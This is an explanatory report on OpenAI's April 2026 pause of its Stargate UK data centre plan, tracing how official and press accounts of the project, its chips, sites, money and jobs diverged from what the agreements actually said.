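# OpenAI's April 2026 pause of its Stargate UK data centre project

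## What OpenAI paused in April 2026

On 9 April 2026 OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, told reporters that it was pausing Stargate UK, a plan to run its AI models on chips in British data centres. OpenAI had announced the plan on 16 September 2025 with the American chip company Nvidia and Nscale, a London firm that builds and operates data centres. In April it said it would go ahead once conditions in Britain, such as regulation and the cost of energy, allowed long-term investment. By early December 2026 it had not announced a restart.

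Stargate is OpenAI's name for its programme to build or rent very large data centres. It began in January 2025 as a $500 billion American venture with the software company Oracle and the Japanese investment group SoftBank. By spring 2026, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026), the name had come to cover all of OpenAI's data centre plans.

OpenAI paused only the British part of Stargate, and some early coverage greatly overstated the size of the pause. The £31 billion in TechRadar's headline, *OpenAI halts £31 billion Stargate UK project over rising energy costs*, is the combined total that Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Google, CoreWeave and others pledged alongside a UK-US technology agreement (Kirkwood, 2026, *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*). Microsoft alone had pledged about £22 billion. OpenAI's announcement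 of the project, *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025), gives no sum.

### The statement and its paraphrases

OpenAI emailed its statement on a Thursday morning. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) quotes the central passage, and The National's *OpenAI puts UK Stargate project on hold over energy costs* has the fullest text, at four sentences. In the first two, OpenAI praises Britain's prospects in AI and mentions its research hub in London. Only the third is about Stargate UK. OpenAI writes that "we continue to explore Stargate UK" and that it will proceed "when the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" make long-term infrastructure investment possible. In the fourth, it promises to keep hiring and to honour a memorandum with the government about AI in public services. A spokesperson gave the same words directly to ITPro for *OpenAI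 hits the brakes on Stargate UK infrastructure project*, so the wording is reliable.

The sentence commits OpenAI to very little. OpenAI gave no date and did not say what electricity price would be low enough or which rule would have to change, and "such as" leaves room for other conditions. It also did not cancel anything. OpenAI had used the word "explore" in September 2025 too, when it said it would explore taking up to 8,000 chips in the first quarter of 2026, so its stated position had hardly changed. But that quarter had ended nine days before the statement, and Verdict reported that OpenAI had not gone through with leasing the chips.

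In that sentence, OpenAI also sets out the energy and regulatory conditions that must hold before it proceeds. Most outlets understandably reported these conditions as the cause of the pause, which is a slightly different claim. Bloomberg's reporters added that the company was reining in its spending ahead of a share listing, a reason OpenAI had not given.

The news organisation Politico is a second source for OpenAI's reasons. Knobloch's *High energy costs and regulations*, an article for the German technology site heise, credits Politico with breaking the story on Wednesday 8 April, a day before the email. (Capacity's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK, citing energy costs and regulation* (2026) credits Bloomberg, whose report came out on the Thursday.) Politico obtained a remark about copyright that is missing from the emailed text. In Knobloch's version, OpenAI said that its investment decisions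 depend on various factors, including predictable rules on matters such as copyright. Verdict's version is stronger: predictable frameworks, including copyright rules, are "central" to those decisions. Both outlets relay the remark at second hand, but it is the best clue to what OpenAI meant by "regulation".

Other writers interpreted the word in different ways. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, wrote of an "unfavourable regulatory environment", while Computing's *UK AI ambitions hit as OpenAI pauses major Stargate investment* calls it "uncertain". DIGIT, a Scottish technology site, pointed to Britain's unfinished framework for regulating AI, and The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026) mentions "copyright rules" in its headline. These are different complaints, because ministers could have ended uncertainty by settling the rules in almost any way, but only a decision in OpenAI's favour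 would have fixed unfavourable rules.

Reports also changed OpenAI's wording on energy, though less severely. OpenAI wrote "the cost of energy", without calling it high. Data Centre Review's *OpenAI puts Stargate UK on pause, cites ‘high energy costs’* puts "high energy costs" in quotation marks, although that phrase does not appear in the text The National printed. The engineering institution IET added an extra "to" to the quoted sentence, which barely affects its meaning.

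Descriptions of the decision also became stronger over time. None of the four sentences in The National contains the word "pause", which comes from the reporters' account of what OpenAI told them. The National wrote that OpenAI was shelving its plans, and a questioner at a committee hearing also used "shelved", according to a transcript from UK Parliament. By late October Kirkwood was describing investment pledges linked to the UK-US deal as abandoned. OpenAI had not changed its own wording. In July, when The Guardian asked whether anyone from the company had visited the project's main site, a spokesperson repeated the April statement, according to a Chinese account of the exchange, 凤凰网's *英国“星际之门”项目被曝为“空头支票”，OpenAI从未实地考察核心选址* (2026).

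Four days after the pause, OpenAI announced its first permanent London office, which has room for 544 people, compared with its London staff of about 200, RTÉ reported. The company was therefore still willing to employ researchers and sales staff in Britain. This is only weak evidence about the data centre plan, since an office uses little electricity and its staff don't need to train models in the country.

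### Who was to do what

Under the September 2025 plan, Nscale would build and run the computing capacity, Nvidia would supply the chips and OpenAI would be the customer. The chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed to draw images on screens. They can carry out huge numbers of simple calculations at once, which AI models require. Companies use GPUs to train models and to run them. Training means adjusting a model's internal numbers over vast amounts of data until it performs well, and running means using the finished model to respond to users' requests.

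OpenAI presented Stargate UK as a way to run its models on sovereign compute, which is computing capacity inside a country and under its law, for uses where jurisdiction matters. The uses OpenAI listed were critical public services, regulated industries such as finance, research projects and national security partnerships. For example, a hospital or bank that may not send its records abroad could have used OpenAI's models on machines in Britain. The focus on running models matters for the copyright explanation because the British dispute over copyright and AI is mainly about training them.

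OpenAI's part in the plan was to "explore offtake" of up to 8,000 GPUs in the first quarter of 2026, with the possibility of reaching 31,000 over time. Offtake, a term from energy and mining, is a customer's agreement to take and pay for output, here computing capacity, from something that someone else builds and owns. OpenAI said it would consider such an agreement. It had gone further with the same builder, Nscale, weeks earlier. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Launches Stargate in Europe With Norwegian Deal* (2025) reports that in July 2025 OpenAI agreed to be an anchor customer for a data centre in Norway that Nscale would own jointly with the Norwegian investor Aker. An anchor customer is a large buyer whose contract allows a developer to raise the money for building. The September announcement in Britain publicly linked OpenAI to Nscale's project and stated its interest in buying capacity, but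 no commitment to do so.

"Investment" is therefore a loose word for what OpenAI held back. As a customer, it would have paid to use the machines, while Nscale would have had to find the capital for buildings and equipment. The pause left Nscale without the project's named customer. Nvidia was both the chip supplier and a shareholder in Nscale, having joined a $1.1 billion funding round led by Aker, according to Nscale's announcement. Nscale also planned to install 4,600 GPUs for British developers in partnership with Nvidia's cloud service, according to Fierce Network's *Nscale, Nvidia and OpenAI launch Stargate UK project*.

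The partners expected to use several British sites and named one, Cobalt Park near Newcastle, in a newly designated AI Growth Zone in north-east England. The government creates these zones to attract data centres, and offers developers there help with planning permission, electricity prices and the grid connection. A grid connection is both the physical link to the electricity network and the contractual right to draw a given amount of power from it. When OpenAI announced the pause, nobody had applied for planning permission for new data centre capacity at Cobalt Park or begun building any, according to Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK*.

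OpenAI gave the size of Stargate UK in chips, but the electricity industry measures data centres in megawatts (MW), the rate at which they use energy. Large customers pay by the megawatt-hour (MWh), the energy used in an hour at a rate of one MW. The Norwegian project allows a rough conversion from chips to megawatts. Its first phase was to provide 230 MW, and ITPro puts its target at 100,000 Nvidia GPUs. If the first phase was meant to power all of those chips, each needs about 2.3 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment. On that assumption, Stargate UK would have drawn about 18 MW with 8,000 GPUs and about 71 MW with the full 31,000. Running continuously for a year, the smaller installation would use about 158,000 MWh.

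The questioner at the parliamentary hearing put Britain's existing data centre capacity at around 1,600 MW. Stargate UK would have added about 1 per cent to that in its first stage and between 4 and 5 per cent at its largest. The first phase of the Norwegian site was more than three times the size of the whole British plan.

### From the memorandum to the autumn of 2026

- July 2025: OpenAI and the British government signed a memorandum of understanding, a statement of shared intent with no legal force, on AI infrastructure and the use of AI in public services.
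- 16 September 2025: OpenAI, Nvidia and Nscale announced Stargate UK, to coincide with President Donald Trump's state visit to Britain.
- 9 April 2026: OpenAI confirmed the pause by email, a day after Politico's report.
- 13 April 2026: OpenAI announced its permanent London office, due to open in 2027.
- 3 July 2026: The Guardian reported that OpenAI had apparently never visited a key site before the announcement, a finding summarised in The Next Web's *OpenAI apparently never visited the site of its flagship UK AI project* (2026).
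- 18 September 2026: Nscale (2026) announced that it had filed with the American securities regulator to sell its shares to the public.
- 18 October 2026: Dina (2026), in *Microsoft reportedly quits Nscale’s UK data centre before IPO*, relayed a report by The Telegraph that Microsoft had withdrawn as anchor tenant of another Nscale project, at Loughton in Essex.
- 8 November 2026: Britain's growth minister said that data centre building would continue as "essential infrastructure", as reported by Chen (2026), in *UK has no plans to slow down AI data center construction*.

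OpenAI's explanation drew doubts almost as soon as it was given. Bill McCluggage, a former deputy chief information officer of the British government, told Computer Weekly that the worries about copyright and energy were "real enough" but "unlikely to be the whole story". The energy explanation can be tested fairly directly, by using the price of electricity per MWh to estimate the bill for a data centre of a given size. The regulatory explanation is harder to test because OpenAI never identified a rule that stood in its way. But other developers faced the same law and the same electricity market, and some of them kept building.

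## The agreements of July and September 2025

Before the pause, OpenAI had signed one agreement with the British government and made one joint announcement with Nscale and Nvidia. As published, neither text obliged OpenAI to build, buy or rent anything in Britain, and neither contained conditions about electricity prices or regulatory change. The conditions OpenAI set in April 2026 were therefore new, at least in public.

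### The memorandum of 21 July

OpenAI and Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology signed the memorandum on 21 July 2025. Sam Altman, the chief executive, signed for OpenAI, and Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, signed for the department. The full text, the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), is about 500 words long and has four sections.

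In Section 1, the two sides set out shared beliefs but assign no tasks. They agree that AI could transform the economy and that Britain should build "sovereign AI", by which they mean that the country should keep driving important research and take an active part in developing the technology.

Each of the other three sections begins with something that OpenAI and the department "will" discuss or look into, then lists what this "may include". In section 2, they will look for ways to use advanced AI models in government and business, for example to help civil servants work faster or to help people find their way around public services. This may include projects in justice, defence and education technology, and workshops on AI skills. Section 4 is about sharing technical information, which may include a bigger role for the AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced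 AI and was already working with OpenAI.

Only Section 3, on infrastructure, bears on data centres. OpenAI will work with the department "to identify potential routes" to deliver the infrastructure priorities in the government's January 2025 AI Opportunities Action Plan. This "may include exploring OpenAI's participation in AI Growth Zones". The parties did not define participation, so OpenAI could have taken part as an investor, a tenant or just an adviser. They named no site, date, number of chips or amount of power. The July text covers training new models in Britain as well as running them, whereas OpenAI later presented Stargate UK only as a way to run them.

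The memorandum ends with a statement that it is "voluntary, not legally binding, and without prejudice to any binding agreements", so either side could withdraw and any contracts they made elsewhere would stand. A further, clumsily worded sentence about procurement seems to mean that signing would not affect the government's later purchasing decisions. No sum of money appears in the memorandum, and the department offered OpenAI nothing on electricity prices, grid connections or copyright.

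The memorandum does not mention Stargate UK, Nscale or Nvidia. Computer Weekly later described Stargate UK as "based on" the memorandum, but OpenAI had written, more accurately, that the project "follows" it.

Officials and OpenAI summarised the memorandum differently on the day they signed it. In the press release *OpenAI to expand UK office and work with government departments*, UK officials wrote that OpenAI planned to "explore investing" in British infrastructure and could look to invest in the growth zones. The word "invest" is not in the memorandum. OpenAI (2025) described the memorandum as a set of "non-binding commitments to explore" and did not mention the growth zones in its summary.

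### Early criticism and the government's case

Critics objected to the vagueness within days. Kirkwood (2025), in *UK Deepens Dependence on US Tech with New OpenAI Partnership*, found it ironic that Britain would pursue sovereign AI with an American company's technology. Kirkwood's main worry was that once a supplier's products are part of critical public systems, the government finds them hard to replace and regulators find it harder to act against the supplier. The article also cites Guardian reporting that ministers had complained about the lack of detail and campaigners about the lack of transparency. Martha Dark, executive director of the campaign group Foxglove, called the agreement more evidence of a "credulous approach to big tech's increasingly dodgy sales pitch".

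Kyle had already argued in the press release that the benefits of AI for the health service and the economy could not be had "without companies like OpenAI", and that the partnership would give Britain "agency" over where the technology went. Critics also complained that the government had made such agreements without inviting competing bids. The closest to an official answer came from a government source, who told The Guardian that a similar agreement with Google Cloud the same month had not gone to tender because no money was changing hands.

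That answer would fit the OpenAI memorandum too, since it involved no purchase. But it doesn't address dependence. A company that has helped a department work out how to use AI has an advantage when the department later starts to buy, and several tools in Humphrey, a set of AI assistants for civil servants, already used OpenAI's models. The infrastructure section created no such dependence, because OpenAI never took up any capacity. When OpenAI paused Stargate UK, it promised to keep working on the part about public services.

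### How "explore" became "take"

The 16 September announcement was one of several technology deals made around Donald Trump's state visit. Nscale issued its press release at 10:30 that evening. By then, Liz Kendall had replaced Kyle as technology secretary, and Kyle had become business and trade secretary.

OpenAI and Nscale used nearly the same sentence about the chips, which suggests that they had agreed on the wording. Under that wording, OpenAI "will explore offtake" of up to 8,000 GPUs in the first quarter of 2026, with "the potential to scale" to 31,000 over time. Because OpenAI said only that it would "explore" taking the chips, and "up to" set a maximum but no minimum, it could have taken none and still done what it had announced.

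Nscale (2025) was firmer about Microsoft in the same release. It said the two companies "have entered a commitment" on a site at Loughton in Essex and gave the exact number of chips there, 23,040, then discussed OpenAI "separately". Nscale evidently distinguished between a customer that had committed and one that had not.

According to NVIDIA (2025), Nvidia's chips would be operating in Nscale's British data centres "by 2026", and OpenAI "is expected to use" them to serve its models. Nvidia did not say how many chips OpenAI would use. The release ends with the standard warning to investors under American securities law that statements about the future, including those about Nvidia's partners, are not guarantees.

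The UK government's *North East England set for billions in investment and thousands of jobs*, published the same day, omitted the hedge and said that the first phase "will see OpenAI take up to 8,000 GPUs" early in 2026. Someone who read only that release would reasonably have concluded that OpenAI had placed an order.

Later versions made stronger claims. On 24 September, the UK government wrote in *North East AI Growth Zone taskforce launched* that up to 8,000 GPUs would be "deployed" early the next year, without saying who would use them. This was a promise to install chips, not a promise that OpenAI would take them. Nscale could install chips without OpenAI as a customer, but OpenAI could not take chips that Nscale had not installed. North Tyneside Council's local version of the release, under the same title, dropped "up to" from the figure. The trade site BusinessCloud reported that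 OpenAI itself would deploy the chips, all of them at Cobalt Park, although the partners had expected to use several sites.

| Text | Who does what | GPUs | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI explores offtake | up to 8,000 | first quarter of 2026 |
| Nscale | OpenAI explores offtake | up to 8,000 | first quarter of 2026 |
| NVIDIA | OpenAI "is expected to use" Nscale's chips | no figure | "by 2026" |
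| UK government, 16 September | OpenAI takes the chips | up to 8,000 | early 2026 |
| UK government, 24 September | Chips go in, user not stated | up to 8,000 | early 2026 |
| North Tyneside Council | Chips go in, user not stated | 8,000 | early 2026 |
| BusinessCloud | OpenAI deploys the chips at Cobalt Park | up to 8,000 | early 2026 |

By the time of the pause, journalists were treating the plan as a promise. The Independent reported in *OpenAI says energy costs and regulation hold back major UK investment* (2026) that OpenAI "had agreed to deploy" the project in the north-east, and The Next Web wrote that the project had "promised" up to 8,000 GPUs. This reading came from officials, who had published it on the first day.

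OpenAI bears some responsibility for it as well. Apart from the sentence about chips, its announcement is confident, stating that Stargate UK "ensures" that OpenAI's models can run on local computing power. Altman, its chief executive, also supplied a statement praising the project, which appears in full or in part in the releases from all three companies and in both government releases of 16 September. This doesn't prove that OpenAI approved the word "take", but the company did contribute to the publicity, and there is no sign that it asked for a correction.

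The larger figure, 31,000, was included in several public totals. Nscale advertised an "overall commitment" of up to 58,640 GPUs in Britain, which is the sum of Microsoft's 23,040, the 4,600 for British developers and the 31,000 that OpenAI might eventually want. More than half of the commitment therefore consisted of chips for which Nscale had no committed customer. Nvidia rounded the total up to 60,000 and described the chips as "now being established" in Britain. It also included them in a national figure of up to 120,000, which the government then repeated. OpenAI's "potential to scale" accounts for about a quarter of those 120,000 chips.

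### The technology partnership and the £31 billion

The week's publicity stemmed from another memorandum, the Technology Prosperity Deal, which the US and UK governments signed on 18 September at Chequers, the prime minister's country house. The White House's text of the *Memorandum of Understanding* covers AI, nuclear energy and quantum computing. On AI, the two governments intend to run joint research programmes, work closely on building "powerful AI infrastructure" and promote exports of "the full stack of chips, data centers, and models", but they name no company or site.

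This memorandum creates no legal obligations and commits neither government to any spending. It was to take effect only alongside "substantive progress" on a wider trade agreement, the Economic Prosperity Deal, and either side could end it by written notice. According to Kirkwood, the deal fell through almost immediately over American farm products, Britain's online safety rules and its digital services tax, a 2 per cent levy on the British revenue of large search, social media and marketplace companies. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that talks had restarted. By late October, under a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, the two governments had still not agreed on the tax or the safety rules. The dispute did not directly stop Stargate UK, because OpenAI and Nscale could sign a lease without a treaty.

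The £31 billion comes from companies' pledges, which the government announced alongside the deal. The headline of Think Digital Partners' *UK and US sign Tech Prosperity Deal worth 31 billion* (2025), published a day before the signing, treats the pledges as part of the deal. The UK government's *US-UK pact will boost advances in drug discovery* lists the pledges. It does not show how officials reached the total, but the new pledges that specify an amount add up to about £31.4 billion, which matches the government's "more than £31 billion".

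| Company | Pledge | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | £22 billion | AI infrastructure and running costs, including the Loughton supercomputer |
| Google | £5 billion | Two years of capital spending, research and engineering |
| CoreWeave | £1.5 billion | AI data centres |
| Salesforce | £1.4 billion | Its British business, up to 2030 |
| AI Pathfinder | over £1 billion | Computing capacity, starting in Northamptonshire |
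| BlackRock | £500 million | Data centres for businesses |
| Scale AI | £39 million | Its European headquarters in London |
| Nvidia | no sum | Investment in start-ups |
| OpenAI | no sum | Stargate UK |

The government lists OpenAI among the firms that "commit a combined £31 billion", but it doesn't attribute any of that sum to OpenAI or give a figure for Nscale's spending on Stargate UK. If the list is complete, the government could have announced the same total without Stargate UK.

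The total also includes the cost of running Microsoft's existing British operations and AI research at Google's London-based subsidiary DeepMind. The government credited the money to "American tech firms", although AI Pathfinder is British and the American pledges alone come to about £30.4 billion. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology later told The Guardian, as quoted by The Next Web, that it was "not playing an active role in auditing these commitments".

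TechRadar confused the package with this one unpriced item in its headline, but its article puts the data centre "alongside £31 billion in wider tech investments". The Guardian appears to have made a similar mistake, since the web address of its report, which Kirkwood links to, contains the words "openai pulls out of landmark 31bn uk investment". The week's other large figures made confusion easy. The government was advertising up to £30 billion for the whole north-east growth zone, and Prolific North's *Thousands of Northern jobs promised in record-breaking £150bn US investment package* reports a larger total that included projects unrelated to AI, such as converting Boeing aircraft for the US Air Force.

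McMahon and Kleinman's BBC article *OpenAI pauses UK data centre deal over energy costs and regulation* called Stargate UK a "multi-billion pound" project and correctly treated the £31 billion as a wider package. The project's cost can be roughly estimated from Nvidia's figures. Nvidia said that it and its partners would invest up to £11 billion for up to 120,000 GPUs, or about £92,000 per GPU. (The government's list has no line for this £11 billion, which presumably overlaps with the sums from Microsoft and CoreWeave.) At that rate, the largest version of the project, with 31,000 GPUs, would have cost about £2.8 billion, which fits the BBC's description, but the only stage with a date, with 8,000 GPUs, would have cost about £730 million.

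### Why each party wanted an announcement

OpenAI wanted partners for OpenAI for Countries, its scheme for working with governments that want their own AI capacity, and it introduced Stargate UK as the scheme's "latest rollout". It offered Britain local computing power and training, including its online academy and support for the government's aim of improving the skills of 7.5 million workers by 2030. OpenAI also had a commercial interest in Britain, which it counted among its top five markets for paying subscribers and for developers who build on its models. Sovereign compute could have added customers that must keep their data in the country, and OpenAI could say it would explore this without spending anything.

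Nscale benefited greatly from OpenAI's name even without a contract. The 31,000 possible chips more than doubled its British total, from 27,640 to 58,640, when it was presenting itself as a global builder with plans for 300,000 GPUs. Nvidia would sell chips regardless of who rented them, and could cite Stargate UK as one of the projects its British investment would power. The American government wanted to export chips, data centres and models together, and a British data centre running OpenAI's models on Nvidia chips was a near-perfect example.

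The British government wanted growth and news for the state visit. Computer Weekly's opinion article *Deconstructing the UK-US Tech Prosperity 'Deal'* argues that memorandums suit both sides because politicians can make important-sounding announcements without the difficult work of procurement and delivery, while big companies can attach themselves to a government and deter competitors without committing money. The argument is polemical, but it fits the July and September texts well.

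The Guardian reported more direct evidence in July 2026. According to 凤凰网's account of the report, several people familiar with the preparations said the government had hurriedly approached Nscale and OpenAI shortly before Trump's visit and asked them to work together on a project at Cobalt Park. One said ministers needed a big announcement. Another said Nscale was taken by surprise and all but forced to take part.

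These sources are anonymous, and their account conveniently shifts the blame from the companies to the government. It would explain why the companies wrote "explore" and why nobody put a figure on the project. It is less convincing about how the companies came together, because OpenAI had already agreed in July to be a customer of Nscale's Norwegian data centre. The government is more likely to have rushed them into naming a British site than to have brought them together.

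## Cobalt Park, the one site that was named

Cobalt Park is a large business park in North Tyneside, just east of Newcastle, and it had data centres long before anyone proposed Stargate UK. Stellium Datacenters, which rents out data centre space, arrived in 2016, when the park's tenants already included IBM, Accenture and HP Enterprise, according to Bdaily (2016). By September 2025 the park had three data centres, according to Computer Weekly's *Government confirms North East as location of second AI growth zone*. All three are colocation centres, where the owner provides the building, power and cooling, and customers bring their own computers.

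Cobalt Park has about 35 MW of data centre capacity in total, Computer Weekly reported in April 2026. Stellium owns and operates at least one of the park's three data centres. Stellium's main building covers 4,264 square metres and is a landing point for undersea cables to the United States and Norway, according to Stellium Datacenters' *Cobalt Park data centre campus has the power and connectivity to support* (2025).

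Stellium Datacenters claims to have much more power available than the park uses. Its marketing page, *AI Growth Zone*, advertises a supply of up to 80 MW direct from the high-voltage grid, with equipment in place to expand to 180 MW. By the rough conversion used earlier, Stargate UK would have needed about 18 MW for its first 8,000 GPUs and about 71 MW for all 31,000. If the existing centres use their full 35 MW and all of it comes out of Stellium's 80 MW, about 45 MW would be left, which is more than enough for the first stage. The whole plan would have needed part of the expansion.

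These figures come from the seller, and the government asked for firmer evidence from applicants for growth zone status. According to NESO, the body that runs Britain's electricity system, a developer could submit either a letter from the grid company confirming a secured connection or allocated capacity, or a detailed plan for a private supply. Still, nothing in the public record suggests that a lack of power at Cobalt Park stopped OpenAI, which complained about the cost of energy, not a shortage.

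### One zone, two sites

Growth zones should ideally have access to at least 500 MW. Cobalt Park could not supply that alone, even at Stellium's most optimistic figure. The government was more specific about the North East zone's second, much larger site, the former Blyth power station at Cambois in Northumberland. QTS, an American data centre company owned by the investment firm Blackstone, is building a campus there. Regional officials expected the whole zone to reach 1,100 MW within six years. If Cobalt Park can provide at most 180 MW, more than 900 MW would have to come from Cambois.

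Because the two sites share a zone, some journalists placed Stargate UK at both. After the pause, Computer Weekly listed the affected locations as North Tyneside and Blyth. The Independent wrote that the project would have used sites "including Cobalt Park near Newcastle and Blyth", which could mean two sites or one park near two towns. OpenAI had referred to "a number of sites" but named only Cobalt Park. The North East Combined Authority, the regional body led by the elected mayor, Kim McGuinness, introduced Stargate UK as "separate from the Blackstone investment" in its release of 16 September 2025.

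The regional property press treated the Blyth scheme and the Cobalt Park project as separate from the start. Place North East's *AI growth zone announced for North East* gives an operator, a designer, a floor area and a planning application for the Blyth scheme, but describes details of the Cobalt Park project as "scant". The publication's later article, *Plans in for West Sleekburn data centre*, refers to Cobalt Park as "previously proposed" for Stargate. No announcement by the partners placed any part of Stargate UK in Northumberland.

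Another mix-up makes Cobalt Park look emptier than it is. The Next Web, summarising The Guardian's reporting, wrote that "the designated supercomputer site was a scaffolding yard". That yard is at Loughton in Essex, where Nscale's customer was to be Microsoft. Cobalt Park has working data centres with paying customers, but it had no visible addition for OpenAI.

### From the announcement to the missed date

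The partners announced Stargate UK in mid-September 2025 and scheduled the first 8,000 GPUs for the first quarter of 2026. That left about six and a half months, too little time to build a large data centre. At Cambois, QTS had outline planning permission in March 2025, began preparing the ground in October 2025 and expects to open in 2028. The first-quarter date was therefore realistic only if Nscale put the chips into an existing building, at Cobalt Park or elsewhere.

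That idea was plausible. AI chips produce a lot of heat in a small space, and Stellium said in September 2025 that it could cool racks drawing up to 200 kilowatts each. Nscale has since used existing buildings for another British project, with the telecoms company BT and Nvidia. The project will provide up to 14 MW across three BT sites, and The Next Web reported in July that it was going ahead. The Next Web called this "a fraction" of what Stargate UK had promised, which is true of the full plan, but it's about three quarters of the power that the first 8,000 GPUs would have needed.

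When OpenAI announced the pause, there was no planning application or construction at Cobalt Park. This is strong evidence that work had not begun on the larger plan of 31,000 GPUs, which would almost certainly have needed new buildings there. It is weaker evidence about the first 8,000, since a company can usually install computers inside an existing hall without planning permission.

The absence of a planning application for the project is still some evidence, because new cooling equipment and generators often stand outside the building and need permission. For example, *Hall 1 Data Centre 1 9 Cobalt Park Way* (2025), a North Tyneside Council public notice dated 23 January 2025, advertised a plan to remove old cooling plant and diesel generators from an existing data hall at the park and install 15 modular units, each with chillers stacked above generators. The notice names no applicant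 and came almost eight months before Stargate UK, so it is poor evidence that anyone was preparing for OpenAI, but it shows the kind of application that a serious upgrade would probably have needed.

Two days after the announcement, Stellium welcomed the growth zone and said it was "delighted to have been chosen" to be part of it, but mentioned neither OpenAI nor Nscale. The simplest explanation is that Stellium had no contract to house OpenAI's chips, since such a contract would have been good publicity. But confidentiality might also explain the omission, or Nscale might have been talking to another owner at the park.

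In early April, Business Matters' *OpenAI's flagship UK data centre hits the buffers in blow to Starmer's* reported that the first-quarter date had passed without construction starting. It said the reasons for the delay were unclear, but that OpenAI and Nscale were understood to be still in commercial negotiations. Both companies declined to comment. It also said OpenAI's American expansion was moving slowly, with SoftBank yet to settle terms for a planned extension in Texas.

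On 9 April, OpenAI blamed energy and regulation for the pause and did not mention any talks with Nscale. The two accounts are compatible, because a data centre's customers normally bear its electricity costs, directly or indirectly, so negotiating OpenAI's payments to Nscale would also have meant negotiating about energy. But the earlier report suggests that the companies had not agreed terms by the time OpenAI was supposed to be using the chips. It is not public whether they disagreed about electricity, the rent for the chips, or the length of OpenAI's commitment. An unfinished contract is a more ordinary reason for missing a date than either of the two that OpenAI gave, and it would have held up the project even if Britain's energy prices had been low.

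On 21 April, Kanishka Narayan, a junior minister in the technology department, answered a parliamentary question about the pause and the growth zone. Narayan began the answer, republished in Parallel Parliament's *AI Growth Zones* (2026), by saying that there had been "no change to energy pricing" since the government announced the zone. If so, OpenAI knew the general level of British prices when it put its name to Cobalt Park, and a rise in prices after September cannot explain the pause. The complaint could still be sincere, since a company may not know what it would actually pay until it negotiates a contract.

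### What The Guardian found in July 2026

On 3 July 2026 The Guardian reported that OpenAI had apparently not visited Cobalt Park before the partners announced the project. The newspaper relied partly on freedom of information requests, which turned up no meetings at the park between local authorities and either OpenAI or Nscale. They did reveal one visit by Nvidia in February 2026, five months after the announcement and a few weeks before the first chips were due to be in use.

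Records of this kind can miss relevant contacts. The law applies only to public bodies, so Stellium and the park's other private owners have no duty to answer. If Nscale's engineers had toured a data hall with its landlord and without a council officer, a council would have no record of the visit. A local authority also might not know about contacts between the companies and central government, which certainly took place. *Zoned by the Applicants* (EuropeanPowell, 2026) reports that Nscale and the investment firm Brookfield met ministers on 3 December 2024. The government released the minutes only in heavily redacted form.

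The Guardian was therefore right to say "apparently". OpenAI could have settled the matter by giving the date of a visit, but it repeated its April statement, neither confirming nor disputing the finding.

The lack of any recorded meeting with Nscale at Cobalt Park is more informative than the lack of a recorded visit by OpenAI. OpenAI was a possible customer for computing capacity, and a customer may leave the inspection of a building to the supplier. Nscale was to provide the capacity. For anything beyond renting space in an existing hall, it would have needed the council's help with planning, roads and perhaps power, and a council that badly wanted the project would have been an obvious host. Together with the empty planning record, the lack of a recorded meeting suggests that the 31,000-GPU version never got beyond an idea, at least at Cobalt Park.

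Local government also seems to have had little part in the decision to create the zone. The campaign group Spotlight on Corruption examined official contacts for its report *Zoned Out*, published on 27 October 2026. EuropeanPowell, a blogger who advised on the report, writes that apart from the formal application, the group found no contact before the designation between the affected local authorities in the North East and the technology department's ministers or most senior officials. This fits what anonymous sources told The Guardian, that the government arranged a hurried announcement for the state visit. It is not proof, because the group did not count contacts with lower-ranking civil servants, who handle most such work.

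### The £30 billion and the 5,000 jobs

The government's two largest figures for the region came out on the same day as Stargate UK, and readers could easily have taken them as a measure of what OpenAI later paused. The combined authority says at the start of its release that the growth zone is set to "bring in £30 billion in investment" and more than 5,000 jobs. Further down, it divides the money into £10 billion that Blackstone "has already committed" at Cambois and "the potential for an additional £20 billion" from unnamed future partners.

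The Guardian found that the £20 billion was hypothetical. Spotlight on Corruption then obtained an explanation of the figure through a freedom of information request. According to EuropeanPowell, the technology department described the £20 billion as an estimate of the additional investment required to use the site's electricity supply. That means officials estimated what it would cost to use all the available power, rather than adding up offers of investment.

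On a rough calculation, Blackstone's £10 billion comes to about £9 million per MW across 1,100 MW. Nvidia's British figures, of £11 billion for 120,000 GPUs, imply about £40 million per MW if each GPU needs 2.3 kilowatts. Blackstone's money might therefore pay for buildings and electrical equipment, but not for the AI chips to fill them as well. The £30 billion total, at about £27 million per MW, is a believable cost for a campus with many of its chips installed. But it is not evidence that anyone intends to pay, because the government could use the same method to produce an estimate of billions of pounds for any site with a large enough grid connection.

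Journalists soon dropped the qualification. Computer Weekly wrote in September 2025 that a further £20 billion was "now expected to be poured into the project". Prolific North's *£30bn investment and 5,000 jobs promised as government announces North East AI* reported "at least a further £20bn expected", which turned a theoretical amount into a minimum.

The jobs figure comes mainly from Cambois too. The combined authority promised "more than 5,000" jobs in the opening line of its September release, but wrote in the body that the investment "could create up to 5,000 jobs in the long term". The government had already promised over 4,000 jobs in September 2024, a year before the zone existed. Foxglove (2026), working with the Financial Times, tried to trace that earlier number. When Chi Onwurah, the MP who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, asked for the source, the government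 said the figure came from Northumberland County Council. EuropeanPowell reports that the department later acknowledged, in reply to a request from Foxglove, that the estimates came from the data centres' developer. Both answers may be true, if the council passed on what it was told by the developer, which was seeking support for its own project.

The North East Combined Authority's *North East AI Growth Zone Prospectus* (2026) sets out QTS's projections.

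| Jobs projected for the QTS campus | Number |
|---|---|
| Construction | 1,200 |
| Running the data centres | 400 |
| Indirect, such as suppliers | 2,700 |
| Total | 4,300 |

The total of 4,300 probably explains the "over 4,000" figure from 2024. Fewer than a tenth of these jobs are permanent posts at the data centres. QTS has permission for ten buildings, which works out at about 40 people in each. According to EuropeanPowell's summary, the combined authority told Spotlight on Corruption that the posts are in site services, shift management, mechanical and electrical work, security and administration. These don't match the release's references to AI research and AI safety. Government officials also reused the North East figure for a growth zone in South Wales and scaled it down to get 3,400 jobs for one in Lanarkshire, Scotland.

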